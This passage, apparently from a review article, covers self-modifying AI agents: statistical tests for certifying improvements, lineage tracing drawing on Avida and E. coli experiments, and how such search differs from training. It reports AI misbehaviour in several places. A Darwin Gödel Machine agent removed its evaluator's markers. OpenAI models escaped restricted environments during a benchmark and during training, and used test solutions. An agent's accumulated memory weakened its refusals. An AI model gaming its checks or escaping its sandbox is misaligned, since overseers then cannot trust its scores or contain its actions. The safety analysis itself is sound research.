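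Stopping early also saves tests, but the simple test above isn't valid if someone checks it repeatedly and stops at a favourable moment. Wu and colleagues offer an alternative that works like a series of bets. The system starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of its current stake, such as 20%, that the candidate will beat the incumbent on the next task. A win multiplies the stake by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ. At the first attempt, the candidate passes when the stake reaches 40, which takes 21 wins if it never loses.

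### What the simulations found

In one simulation, a system could change a setting of a method for calculating integrals, and its score was the share of 36 problems solved accurately enough. Wu and colleagues knew the true value of every setting, so they could count the mistakes. They ran each selection rule 2,000 times for 40 rounds:

| Rule | Runs with a false commitment | Final score | Paired tests per run |
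|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after a quick check on 8 problems | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Also test each change at the 5% level | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

The quick check alone let harmful changes through in about three quarters of the runs, so a proper test was useful. But the shared error budget had no benefit over an ordinary 5% test here and used slightly more resources. When the problems required greater accuracy, even the quick check made no mistakes and reached the same final score as the other two rules that accept changes.

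A second simulation used invented changes with known effects. With ordinary 5% tests, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs contained a false commitment, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% with the Statistical Gödel Machine. Ordinary testing did far better than the 98% calculation might suggest. In one setting, an average of only about four useless changes per run passed the first check, and the betting test accepts useless changes less often than its nominal 5%.

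The stricter rule also rejected more good changes. In the setting where the largest improvements were 10 points, it accepted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run, while ordinary testing accepted 1.30. At the tenth attempt it had only a 4.6% chance of recognising a 10-point improvement, because the simulation allowed at most 512 tests. Even the best possible test with that limit would have had a 14.6% chance.

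Almost all the mistaken changes that the stricter rule prevented would have had no effect. Under ordinary testing, harmful changes already affected at most one run in 2,000. The extra protection was therefore not worthwhile in these simulations. It would be more useful where proposals are more often harmful, or where a bad change is hard to undo.

Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on a real image classifier. They trained three variants of the current model with different learning rates and tested the most promising one on 25,000 images from a reserved pool. The first candidate corrected 3,941 of the current model's errors and made 954 new ones, so the system adopted it. The second candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development data, but on the reserved images it corrected 401 errors and made 405 new ones, so the system kept the current model. In a final check on 12,804 other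 images, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points ahead.

In this run, the procedure worked from start to finish and caught a gain that was probably luck, but two decisions are too few to show whether the error rate is right over a long run. Testing was also unusually quick, with each confirmation taking about half a minute, compared with about four hours of training. The random draws came from a fixed pool, so strictly speaking the certificate covers accuracy on that pool, not on images in general.

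In the revision, Wu and colleagues no longer count earlier training experiments as certified improvements when the lower confidence bound on the gain is below zero. In one such experiment, on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the average gain over 25 pairs of runs was 2.35 points, but the lower bound was almost 80 points below zero.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Theorem 1 limits mistakes but does not guarantee progress, since a system that rejects every change satisfies it. Wu and colleagues also prove that if each attempt can gather only a limited strength of evidence, and the levels αₖ add up to a finite total, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes. Their bound on the number of changes is far too large to predict when the last one will come, and it does not apply to a system that gathers stronger evidence over time.

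The rule also rejects stepping stones, because the certificate compares only the two versions' present scores, while the original Gödel machine's proof also accounts for what a change may lead to. With enough tests, the rule would reject version C in the earlier table of coding agents, and the search would stay at 48. Rudolph's theorem assumes that the search can reach every state, but here a statistical test may prevent that.

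The theorem also doesn't cover anything outside U, such as the coding agent's rule about asking before it deletes files. Developers could test such a safeguard as a separate requirement, but they would have to allow for measurement error, and a fixed margin for each update would risk the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues described. Because U is an average, a change that helps slightly on most tasks but destroys a database once in 10,000 may still raise it.

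Changing the objective ends the chain of certified improvements. If an agent improves at Python tasks and its users switch to Rust, the old certificates don't cover its new work. Even a change in how the system processes scores can change which candidates count as improvements. Suppose a candidate gains 1 point on 60% of tasks and loses 10 on the other 40%. If the evaluator counts every loss as just 1 point, the average is a gain of 0.2 points, but the true average is a loss of 3.4.

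The theorem's most important assumption is that the system can't interfere with its own tests. Wu and colleagues call the part that must stay fixed a protected verification layer. It contains the evaluator, the code that runs the statistical test, access to the reserved data, and the record of how much error budget remains. The theorem doesn't show how to protect any of these, so that has to be done by ordinary engineering. The guarantee doesn't cover a system that rewrites its own verifier.

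The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114, which removed the markers its evaluator relied on, shows how easily this assumption can fail. More testing would not have helped, because every additional test would have given the same false result. A certificate would have correctly shown, with high confidence, only that the measured score had improved.

### SEA: agents that change their own test conditions

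Theorem 1 holds even when earlier results influence later candidates, but it requires a fixed distribution of tasks. A deployed agent may change that distribution. If an agent gets better at long programming jobs, for example, people may start giving it longer ones. The agent may also write some of its own tests or produce the data it later learns from.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a system called SEA that tries to allow for this. One of its components builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. It runs the current and the proposed scaffold on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts a penalty:

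adjusted bound = lower bound on the gain − ε · W₁

W₁ measures how far the change shifts the distribution of rewards, and ε is meant to capture how sensitive the agent's environment is to changes in the agent. The gate accepts the change if the adjusted bound is above a small negative tolerance. A negative tolerance allows slight losses, so a long series of accepted changes could in principle cause a gradual decline.

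The main difficulty is that nobody can measure ε reliably while the system is running, so the designers have to choose a value. Sengupta acknowledges this, and says it is unproved whether the statistical guarantees hold in combination when the agent shapes its own test conditions. He also points out that when a theorem's assumptions are broken, its conclusion may still be true, but the theorem is no longer a reason to rely on it.

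A natural way to spread an error budget of δ over an unlimited number of changes is to allot δ/[2k log²(k + 1)] to the k-th change. Those amounts add up to about 1.69δ, so an intended error limit of 5% would actually be about 8.5%. Sengupta replaces the 2 with about 3.39, which brings the total back to δ.

The experiments provide no evidence that the gate can find improvements. In its only reported run, on 52 SWE-bench tasks, it accepted no changes, which Sengupta noticed in the event log. That run solved 36 tasks, more than any other configuration in the comparison, but a control run with the same active components solved 29, so the difference must have been chance. The score alone would have made the gate look like the best component.

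It also casts doubt on the main result. The full system solved 34 tasks with the same model, five more than the control, but chance had produced a larger difference. The full system didn't include this gate because each round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the other controllers combined.

### Safe Harness: protecting what already works

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026, first released as *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*), Cai, Zhang and colleagues study agents that change their scaffold but not their model. Such agents often learn from failed tasks, and a change that repairs those failures may break something that used to work. The paper's proposed rule, Two-Gate validation, therefore measures repairs and breakages separately.

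Let Z be the share of tasks the current agent fails, L the contribution of those tasks to the overall gain, and D the average size of the change on tasks it used to solve. If D is at most d, then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) · d

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a change adds 6 points to its overall score by letting it solve some of them. On the other 60%, the change shifts success rates by an average of at most 5 points. Even if every shift is a loss, these losses subtract at most 0.6 × 5 = 3 points from the overall score, so the agent still gains at least 3.

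The actual rule uses estimates, so it also subtracts allowances for sampling error. It accepts a change only if L is large enough, D is small enough, and the guaranteed minimum gain is still positive. Cai and colleagues prove that the total gain over a whole run is at least the sum of the accepted changes' minimum gains, except with a small probability that the designers choose. This is more informative than Theorem 1, which guarantees only that each gain is above zero.

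They point out that a test can only choose from what the agent has proposed. If each proposal has a 5% chance of meeting the requirements, then 20 independent proposals have a 64% chance of including at least one that does, and no test can raise the chance of adopting such a proposal above that. They also construct a case in which a good first update leaves the agent unable to propose another, so a certificate for one change doesn't guarantee that the agent can keep improving.

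The rule also stops accepting new versions once an agent's success rate is high enough. Suppose an agent already succeeds on 94% of tasks and the permitted change on those tasks is 5 points. The rule must allow for a loss of 0.94 × 5 = 4.7 points. If the allowance for measurement error is another 2 points, a new version would have to gain more than 6.7 points. Only 6 are available, so the rule would reject even a perfect agent. A second rule avoids this particular limit by measuring how much each candidate loses on the tasks the agent already solves, instead of assuming the largest permitted loss.

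Testing still takes more runs as a system nears a perfect score. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs any reliable test needs grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the remaining gap to a perfect score. Halving the gap at least doubles this minimum. The constant in their bound is small, so the bound describes how the number of runs grows but isn't useful for planning how many to do.

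A cautious test can miss many improvements. Cai and colleagues generated 288 changes to an agent, tested each on 48 tasks from DS-1000, a benchmark of data science problems, and accepted two. When they evaluated all the working candidates on separate tasks, about 95 of the 288 appeared to meet the target for improvement.

Many of those 95 were probably lucky, since the separate evaluation used only 56 tasks in each of its four settings. Three had stronger evidence, and fresh runs confirmed one of them. The original test had estimated that this change added 14.6 points by solving tasks the agent used to fail. But with so few tasks, the lower bound on that estimate was only 3.8 points, below the required 5, so the system rejected a real improvement.

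## Avida and Lenski's bacteria: reconstructing how a result arose

A statistical test can help decide whether to adopt a change. After many changes, people may also want to know how the agent came to work as it does, for example if it has started deleting files without asking. They can try to find out which changes led to this behavior, what each contributed, and whether another run would have produced something similar.

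Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In the earlier table of coding agents, knowing version F's lineage doesn't tell us how much of its score comes from the new tool, or how often a new search from A would find the tool. Two long-running projects in experimental evolution have studied all three questions, one with computer programs and the other with bacteria.

### Avida's complete record of ancestors

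Like Ray's Tierra, Avida is a platform for self-copying programs, but programs in Avida can get extra processing time by computing logical functions. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complicated ability evolves.

Each run began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but could not compute any of the nine rewarded functions. Copying errors changed the programs at random. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match, so the inputs 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Computing one of the simplest functions doubled a program's processing speed, while computing EQU multiplied it by 32. The only logical operation available to the programs was "not and", and computing EQU requires correctly combining at least five of these operations.

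EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In one of them, the researchers examined every ancestor of the program that was most common at the end. That program was 344 steps from the original, counting only generations in which a program differed from its parent, and EQU first appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 increased fitness (the expected rate of reproduction), 48 had no effect on it, and 18 reduced it.

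Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, and may have survived only because a useful mutation soon followed in the same program. But two reduced it by more than half. One of these, at step 110, destroyed the program's ability to compute one of the simplest functions. EQU appeared at the next step. To test whether EQU depended on the step-110 mutation, the researchers undid it in the first program that could compute EQU, and the program lost that ability.

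The step just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 populations, and in three of those, undoing it removed EQU. This is stronger evidence for stepping stones than the two drops in score in the Darwin Gödel Machine's winning lineage, which may have been noise.

### Knock-out tests and their blind spot

The researchers also replaced instructions one at a time with an instruction that does nothing, to test what each contributed. The first program to compute EQU in the population they examined had 60 instructions, and 35 of the 60 replacements left it unable to compute EQU.

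A single mutation produced EQU, but earlier mutations had built most of what EQU required. Of the 35 instructions, 27 had arisen since the original program, and 26 of those were present before EQU appeared. The program also needed 22 of the 35 for simpler functions.

In another population, the test found only 17 essential instructions, although the shortest program the researchers had managed to write by hand for EQU had 19. The count was low because the evolved program was partly redundant. If either of two instructions can do the same job, removing just one changes nothing, so the test counts neither. Lenski and colleagues therefore treat their counts as minimums.

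### How often EQU evolved, and by which routes

The 50 populations started out identical and differed only in their random numbers, so they also show how repeatable the result was. EQU evolved in 23 of them, which means the chance of evolving it in a run of that length was probably between 33% and 60%. Those populations took very different routes to EQU. It first appeared after between 51 and 721 steps, and none of the simpler functions was present in every population just before it appeared.

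The reward scheme made a much bigger difference. The researchers tried all 36 ways of removing the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%), and the difference from the original 46% could be due to chance. But when they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these populations went through nearly twice as many different programs on average.

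A self-modifying agent could face the same difficulty if its evaluator gave credit only for complete solutions to very hard tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because a language model can propose several coordinated edits at once, while mutations in Avida very rarely produced such a combination in one step.

### Replaying the evolution of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample. Researchers can revive the frozen bacteria and restart evolution from an earlier point. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and much more citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present.

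For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate. Then one became unusually cloudy, a sign of many more cells. Blount's dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), reports that the laboratory at first suspected contamination and restarted the population from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. It turned cloudy again within weeks. Tests showed that the cells were descendants of the original strain and could grow on citrate. Screening of older samples found the first citrate users at generation 31,500.

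Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested two explanations for why the ability took so long to evolve and why it evolved in only one population. It might require one extremely rare mutation, in which case cells from any generation should be equally unlikely to acquire it. Or it might depend on mutations that had already accumulated in that population, in which case cells from later generations should be more likely to acquire it.

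The second possibility is an example of historical contingency, in which one change depends on an earlier one. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* points out that this meaning gets confused with another sense of "contingency", that an event is merely unlikely. A historically contingent outcome may become quite likely once the earlier change has happened.

The researchers revived bacteria from different generations and watched for new citrate users. They found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Across all the experiments, 13 of the 270 clones tested, each grown from a single cell, produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants. All 13 came from generation 20,000 or later.

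This supports contingency, since a rare mutation equally likely in every generation should not have arisen more often in the later clones. But even the later clones very rarely evolved the ability to use citrate, so a clone that produced no citrate users might still have carried the necessary earlier mutations. We therefore can't reliably tell from the replays which clones had them.

### What the genes added

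Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 29 clones in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012). *E. coli* already has a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. In the clones that could use citrate, a duplication of 2,933 DNA letters had placed a second copy of this gene beside a genetic switch that works in oxygen.

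The researchers tested this explanation in two ways. They examined thirteen bacteria that had descended from a citrate user but lost the ability, and all thirteen had also lost the duplication. They also inserted the new arrangement into a late clone that couldn't use citrate, which gave it a weak ability to do so. The clone started growing on citrate more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, long after the next daily transfer would normally have happened. Further copies of the arrangement later made the ability much stronger.

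The effect also depended on the rest of the genome. Even with many copies of the new arrangement, the original strain grew slowly and erratically on citrate, whereas a clone from the branch that had produced the citrate users grew well. Earlier mutations must therefore have helped the bacteria benefit from the new one. Blount and colleagues inferred from the family tree and the replays that there were at least two. They had a candidate for one but couldn't test it, because repeated attempts to move it between strains failed.

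The mutants from the replays showed that the final step could happen in several ways. All 19 the researchers examined had mutations affecting the same citrate gene. Eight had duplications similar to the original one, though no two had the same boundaries, and six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted near the gene.

Six years later, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) still described the full set of events behind the innovation as unknown. It concluded that the innovation depended on the population keeping its potential to adapt until competition subsided. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) continues a dispute over how much the case shows about contingency. One alternative explanation for the delay is that the experiment's daily routine gives weak citrate users little advantage.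 This may well have contributed, but it doesn't by itself explain why only later clones produced citrate users in the replays.

### Applying this to self-modifying agents

Anyone with the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive can read every edit in the best agent's lineage, so the archive shows descent about as well as Avida's records do.

Working out what each edit contributed is harder. The usual method is ablation, which means removing a part and measuring what changes, like the knock-out tests in Avida. Suppose we test the new tool in the coding agent and the instructions that go with it, and the instructions without the tool score 35, an invented figure to complete the example:

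| New tool | Matching instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 40 |
| yes | no | 33 |
| no | yes | 35 |
| yes | yes | 57 |

Removing the tool from the finished agent lowers its score by 22 points, and removing the instructions lowers it by 24. These losses add up to 46 points, although the two changes together raised the score by only 17. Each loss includes the benefit of having both together, so the sum counts that benefit twice. When parts are redundant, as in the Avida program with 17 essential instructions, removing one at a time instead understates their contribution.

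One way to divide the credit is to use each change's Shapley value, which is its average effect over every order in which the changes could have been added. The tool lowers the score by 7 if it comes first and raises it by 22 if it comes second, for an average of 7.5. The instructions average 9.5. The two values add up to 17, but calculating them requires the score of every combination, and the archive has scores only for the combinations that occurred along the way.

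Ten changes, each present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Removing one change at a time takes 10 tests besides the full version, and removing every pair takes another 45. Neither would reveal an effect that needs three changes together. An eleventh change doubles the total to 2,048. At $350 for each test on 60 SWE-bench tasks, 1,024 tests would cost about $358,000, and each score could still be off by several points. Some combinations may not run, because one edit changes code that another introduced.

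In practice, researchers would test the combinations they had reason to suspect, or a carefully chosen sample, assuming that most changes don't interact in large groups. This may be good enough for an agent whose edits are ordinary software features. It would have been less useful for Thompson's circuit, where disabling cells showed that some mattered but not how.

A simple starting agent makes it easier to identify what evolution added. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) starts with an agent that makes one attempt at a mathematical proof and checks it once. If later versions repair failed proofs or search for alternatives, the evolutionary process must have added those abilities to the workflow. But this doesn't show which edits were responsible, and the language model may have learned such methods from its training data.

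### Rerunning a search

Researchers have to rerun a search with new random choices to find out whether it would produce a similar agent again. Repeating the same random choices would at best reproduce the same result, without showing how likely that result was. The experiments with twelve bacterial populations and with Avida's 50 are parallel replay experiments, the term *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) uses for experiments in which identical populations evolve separately. Running the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search 50 times, at about $22,000 per run, would cost about $1.1 million.

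An archive also lets researchers restart from earlier versions, as Blount did with frozen bacteria. They could start one set of runs just before a particular change and another just after it. If the change raised the chance of reaching some later ability from 10% to 50%, they would need roughly 20 runs in each set to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Full-length runs would cost about $880,000 in total.

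More money doesn't help if the foundation model is no longer available. Researchers can thaw a frozen bacterium and grow it again, but a stored scaffold has to call a model that usually runs on another company's computers. Once the company withdraws that model, outsiders can read the old agents but can't rerun the original search. Using a newer model would test something else, since the same scaffold can behave very differently with another model. Researchers can avoid this by using a model whose weights they can save, and by saving the exact software and tasks with it.

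*Code Is the Body* (2026) describes a system that deliberately leaves model weights and the state of the model service out of an agent's lasting identity, so the owner can replace the model without creating a new agent. But anyone trying to reconstruct the agent's behaviour would also need a record of which model was in use at each point.

### What the code doesn't reveal

An agent can change a great deal while its code stays the same. After SE-Agent filled its memory with programming strategies, the model refused far fewer malicious requests, but a history of code edits alone would have shown no change. Keeping dated copies of the memory would help, since people can read the notes in it.

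Changes to weights are harder to trace, especially in agents that train on data they have generated themselves. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers agents of this type. Saving the model before and after each update doesn't reveal which examples caused a new behaviour. Researchers would also need the training data, and even reading all of it might not be enough.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They instructed one language model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. The data contained no references to cats, yet the student sometimes acquired the trait and, when asked about its favourite animal, might answer, "Purrfect! Cats,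 of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also showed it in a smaller Qwen model. Other researchers later found it in a Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of changing all the original ones. If this is right, the danger depends on the training method, and other methods may avoid it. Outsiders can't easily check this for the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't fully disclose how its service trains them.

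In these experiments, people deliberately gave the teacher its traits, so the results don't show how often a self-modifying agent would pass on a trait by accident. But an agent that trains on its own output is both teacher and student. If it had acquired an unwanted habit, someone could inspect its exercises, find only ordinary numbers or code, and miss how the habit reached the next version. A useful record would therefore include which version of the model generated each batch of data, and with what instructions.

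### Reconstructing descent from incomplete records

A central archive works well when one program creates and stores every version, but it's harder to maintain when copies spread across many computers and some disappear. Hereditary stratigraphy, a method from digital evolution, instead attaches a record of descent to each copy. *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models* (2024) explains that each new generation inherits its parent's record and adds a random value, called a fingerprint.

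Suppose two agents have these records:

- first agent: 7, 2, 9, 4, 1
- second agent: 7, 2, 9, 8, 3

The first three values match and the fourth doesn't, so the agents probably share their ancestors up to generation 3 and had separated by generation 4. The mismatch proves they split, but a match is weaker evidence because two separate lines can draw the same value by chance. This happens one time in ten with ten possible values, and less than 0.4% of the time with 256.

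To save space, the agents could keep only the values from generations 1, 3 and 5. Their records would then show only that they separated sometime between generations 3 and 5. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) uses records at four levels of detail to test how such gaps affect reconstructed family trees. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (2024) compares the method with complete tracking and finds that each does better in some circumstances.

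The fingerprints show when lines separated, but not what changed. They also work only if every copy preserves them. A self-modifying agent that can edit its own record could delete it as clutter, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 removed its markers. So the code that adds and protects the fingerprints would have to be in the fixed part.

Some recent designs for self-modifying agents record each agent's parentage. In *Code Is the Body*, a program called Genesis creates a descendant only from an ancestor with no unrecorded edits. Genesis saves the identifier of the exact version it copied and gives the descendant a permanent record of its direct parent. Following these records backwards gives the lineage, but an identifier can't restore an ancestor's code if somebody has deleted it.

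*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* proposes treating a lineage as a series of digitally signed releases. A signature can show who approved a version and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the approved changes were good. The proposal also lets an agent combine parts from several parents, so its ancestry would be a branching network instead of a single chain.

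When there is no trustworthy record, an agent's behaviour may still reveal its origin. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives Self-Evolution*, put a hidden mark in an agent that searches for objects in simulated households. When several places were about equally likely to contain an object, a secret key decided which one the agent searched first. The order made no measurable difference to the agent's success, but someone who knew the key could recognise the pattern.

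Automatic search programs then rewrote the agent's code without any information about the mark. In 134 new games, the researchers detected the mark in 62 of the 76 copies whose relevant file had changed, or 82%. They detected it in 34 of 36 copies after one accepted rewrite of the file, but in only 28 of 40 after two or more. There was one false alarm in 1,400 tests of programs that had never carried this kind of mark.

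The model that wrote the changes mattered even more. Using one search program, the researchers detected the mark in 34 of 35 copies rewritten by Qwen3.6 and in none of six rewritten by gpt-oss-120b. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that an agent has a different origin. Li and colleagues designed the test for rewriting that damages the mark by accident, and don't claim that it would withstand someone who knows how the mark works. A clear detection establishes a shared ancestor but not what has changed since.

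## How self-modifying search differs from training

A training run usually ends with one set of weights, so everyone who later tests or uses the model is working with the same thing, whereas a self-modifying agent may be a different program a week later. This matters for oversight because many governance frameworks focus on a model's intended use and capabilities. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that such frameworks do not by themselves identify when a static system has become a population of changing ones.

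| | Training run | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent that stores memories in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping point | preset number of rounds, or convergence | end of the machine's lifetime | 80 iterations | none, until someone switches it off |
| Objective | fixed loss or reward | utility function, replaceable only after a proof | fixed benchmark score | feedback on each task |
| Who writes the update rule | people | people at first, later the machine | people write the search, agents write the edits | people write the rule for storing notes |
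| What a version inherits | all the weights | whatever the last rewrite left in place | its parent's code | all the stored notes |
| What gets evaluated | the final model and some earlier versions | each rewrite, by proof | each new agent, on 10 to 200 tasks | often only the latest task |
| How long an evaluation stays valid | until the weights or the use change | as long as the axioms are true | until the next edit | until the next note |

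The Huxley-Gödel Machine and AIDE² would have much the same entries as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Hyperagents differs mainly in the third row, because its agents can also edit the code that writes the edits.

### Stopping point and objective

People can often tell when to stop a training run, because further rounds waste money once the loss hardly changes. People also decide when to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine, but they have no such signal. Its run ended after 80 iterations, and the next one might have produced a much better agent from a branch the search had barely explored.

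The end of training also gives developers a pause to test a model that has stopped changing. Some newer systems have no such pause. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run and can combine these revisions with updates to the model itself.

Self-modifying search and training differ less clearly in their objectives. Sheth and colleagues argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) that open-ended systems do not optimise a fixed, explicit objective, so their goals can change over their lifetime. That doesn't describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose benchmark stayed the same throughout. It better fits the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which can replace its evaluators, and it also fits an agent that learns from whatever its customers reward. Ordinary development changes objectives too, for example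 from predicting the next word to earning a reward, but people decide on those changes.

### Update rule and inheritance

Gradient descent applies the same formula at every step, and the network can't damage that formula however badly it performs. A coding agent that modifies itself can break its own file editor, which it needs to make the next change. This is the clearest difference in the table, and it is largest in Hyperagents.

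Each training step starts from all the weights the previous step left, just as a child agent in self-modifying search starts from all of its parent's code. But training normally overwrites the old weights unless someone saves a copy, while an archive keeps old agents available as parents. Two branches can then develop in different directions, and a weakness in one need not affect the other.

### What a test covers, and for how long

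The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent before that agent can produce others, whereas developers don't examine every intermediate network in a training run as a possible product. Evolutionary search may therefore involve more evaluation than training does, but most of that evaluation covers only the agent's score.

Tests of a frozen model can also be incomplete or become outdated, even though its weights don't change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks had revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

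A second reason to doubt an old test result for a self-modifying agent is that the agent itself has changed since the test. A result for version A is direct evidence about A, and applying it to version F requires a reason to think that the edits in between preserved the tested property.

### The case for a difference of degree

Evolution, which tries random changes, can be equivalent to training, which calculates a direction, although people often contrast the two. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies neuroevolution, in which random changes to a network's weights replace the gradient. Each step adds a small random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every weight. If the loss L does not rise, the algorithm keeps the change. If L rises by ΔL, the algorithm keeps the change with probability e^(−β·ΔL), so it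 accepts fewer such changes when β is larger.

To see why this imitates training, take a single weight and suppose that the loss rises with slope g as the weight increases. Half of the random changes lower the weight, and the network keeps all of them. The other half raise it, and the network rejects a few of those, especially the larger ones. Counting each rejection as no movement, the average movement for small σ is

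average change in the weight per step = −(βσ²/2) · g

This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. With σ = 0.01, β = 10 and a slope of 0.5, the weight falls by an average of 0.00025 per step. The random part of each step is about 40 times larger, but the random parts partly cancel out. After about 1,600 steps on the same slope, the total downhill movement is as large as the total random movement.

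Whitelam and colleagues checked this formula on a network with a single hidden layer, and the average of 1,000 independent mutation runs came close to gradient descent. On a deeper network with 7,489 weights, they tested the strictest rule, which accepts no increase in the loss. This rule corresponds to a form of gradient descent whose step length hardly depends on the slope, and the average of 100 runs was essentially the network that this form produced. The strictest rule may never reach the lowest loss. A finite β lets the search accept temporary increases in the loss, so with enough time it can escape a local minimum.

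The result of training also depends on its history. For example, the loss L(θ) = (θ² − 1)² is zero at both θ = 1 and θ = −1. Gradient descent with small steps ends at 1 if it starts at 0.1, and at −1 if it starts at −0.1. A large network has far more possible endpoints, and the random starting weights and the order of the examples influence which one it reaches.

In reinforcement learning, the model's current behaviour also determines which attempts the next update can learn from, so a coding model that never runs the tests can't be rewarded for running them. To this extent, the model influences its own later changes during training, even though it doesn't write the update rule.

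The Darwin Gödel Machine is less open-ended than a reader might expect from its name and archive. Its budget and models were fixed, and no agent can score more than 100% on its benchmark. One could reasonably describe it as an expensive way to optimise a scaffold, with people choosing the target and the stopping point as they do in training.

### Agents that escaped during training and testing

An incident in July 2026 supports the same side of the argument, because it showed that a model can cause trouble before anyone has a finished version to evaluate. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in a package server during an internal cybersecurity benchmark and reached the internet. They then accessed test solutions in a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted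 environments*.

That happened during an evaluation, but in September a model reached the live internet during training, through a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

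In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. After the September breach, it stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, The Tribune reports.

OpenAI also published guidelines for reinforcement learning that include safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September, so OpenAI did not yet require every run to wait for one. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had already introduced safety cases. It also required evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model moved from research to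 internal use and from there to release.

These measures supervise training from the start, as critics also want for self-modifying agents. But the incidents don't show that the two processes are alike in every respect. An escape is a single event unless the update rule rewards it, in which case the next version is more likely to behave the same way. OpenAI's guidelines therefore tell developers to avoid rewarding such exploits. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade the people who monitor that reasoning.

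### The case for a difference of kind

The correspondence with gradient descent holds only for small changes to a single network. Whitelam and colleagues state that it doesn't extend to interacting populations or to changes in a network's structure. With larger mutations, a network may still learn, but it no longer follows the path of gradient descent. Code edits have no equivalent of a small mutation, since deleting one line can remove a safeguard.

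A simple bound shows what follows for testing. Suppose version A behaves unsafely on 1% of tasks, and each later change can raise that rate by at most d. After k changes, the rate is at most

1% + k · d

If d is 0.001 points, a hundred changes can add only 0.1 points, and the old test is still informative. With an unrestricted code edit, d may be 99 points, so the bound is useless after a single edit. The earlier misevolution experiments found both patterns, a gradual decline in the self-trained models and a sudden one in the customer service agent.

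A test early in a training run can also become outdated, even if each step changes the model only slightly, because a run may contain a million steps. Developers get around this by testing the model after the last step, but they can't do that with a self-modifying system that has no last step.

Future edits are also harder to predict from past ones because the improver changes. Suppose people examine 500 edits and find that one in 50 weakens a safeguard. The rate could differ in the next 500, because those edits will come from agents that the first 500 produced. In gradient descent, at least the update formula stays the same from one run to the next, so earlier runs are better evidence about a similar new run.

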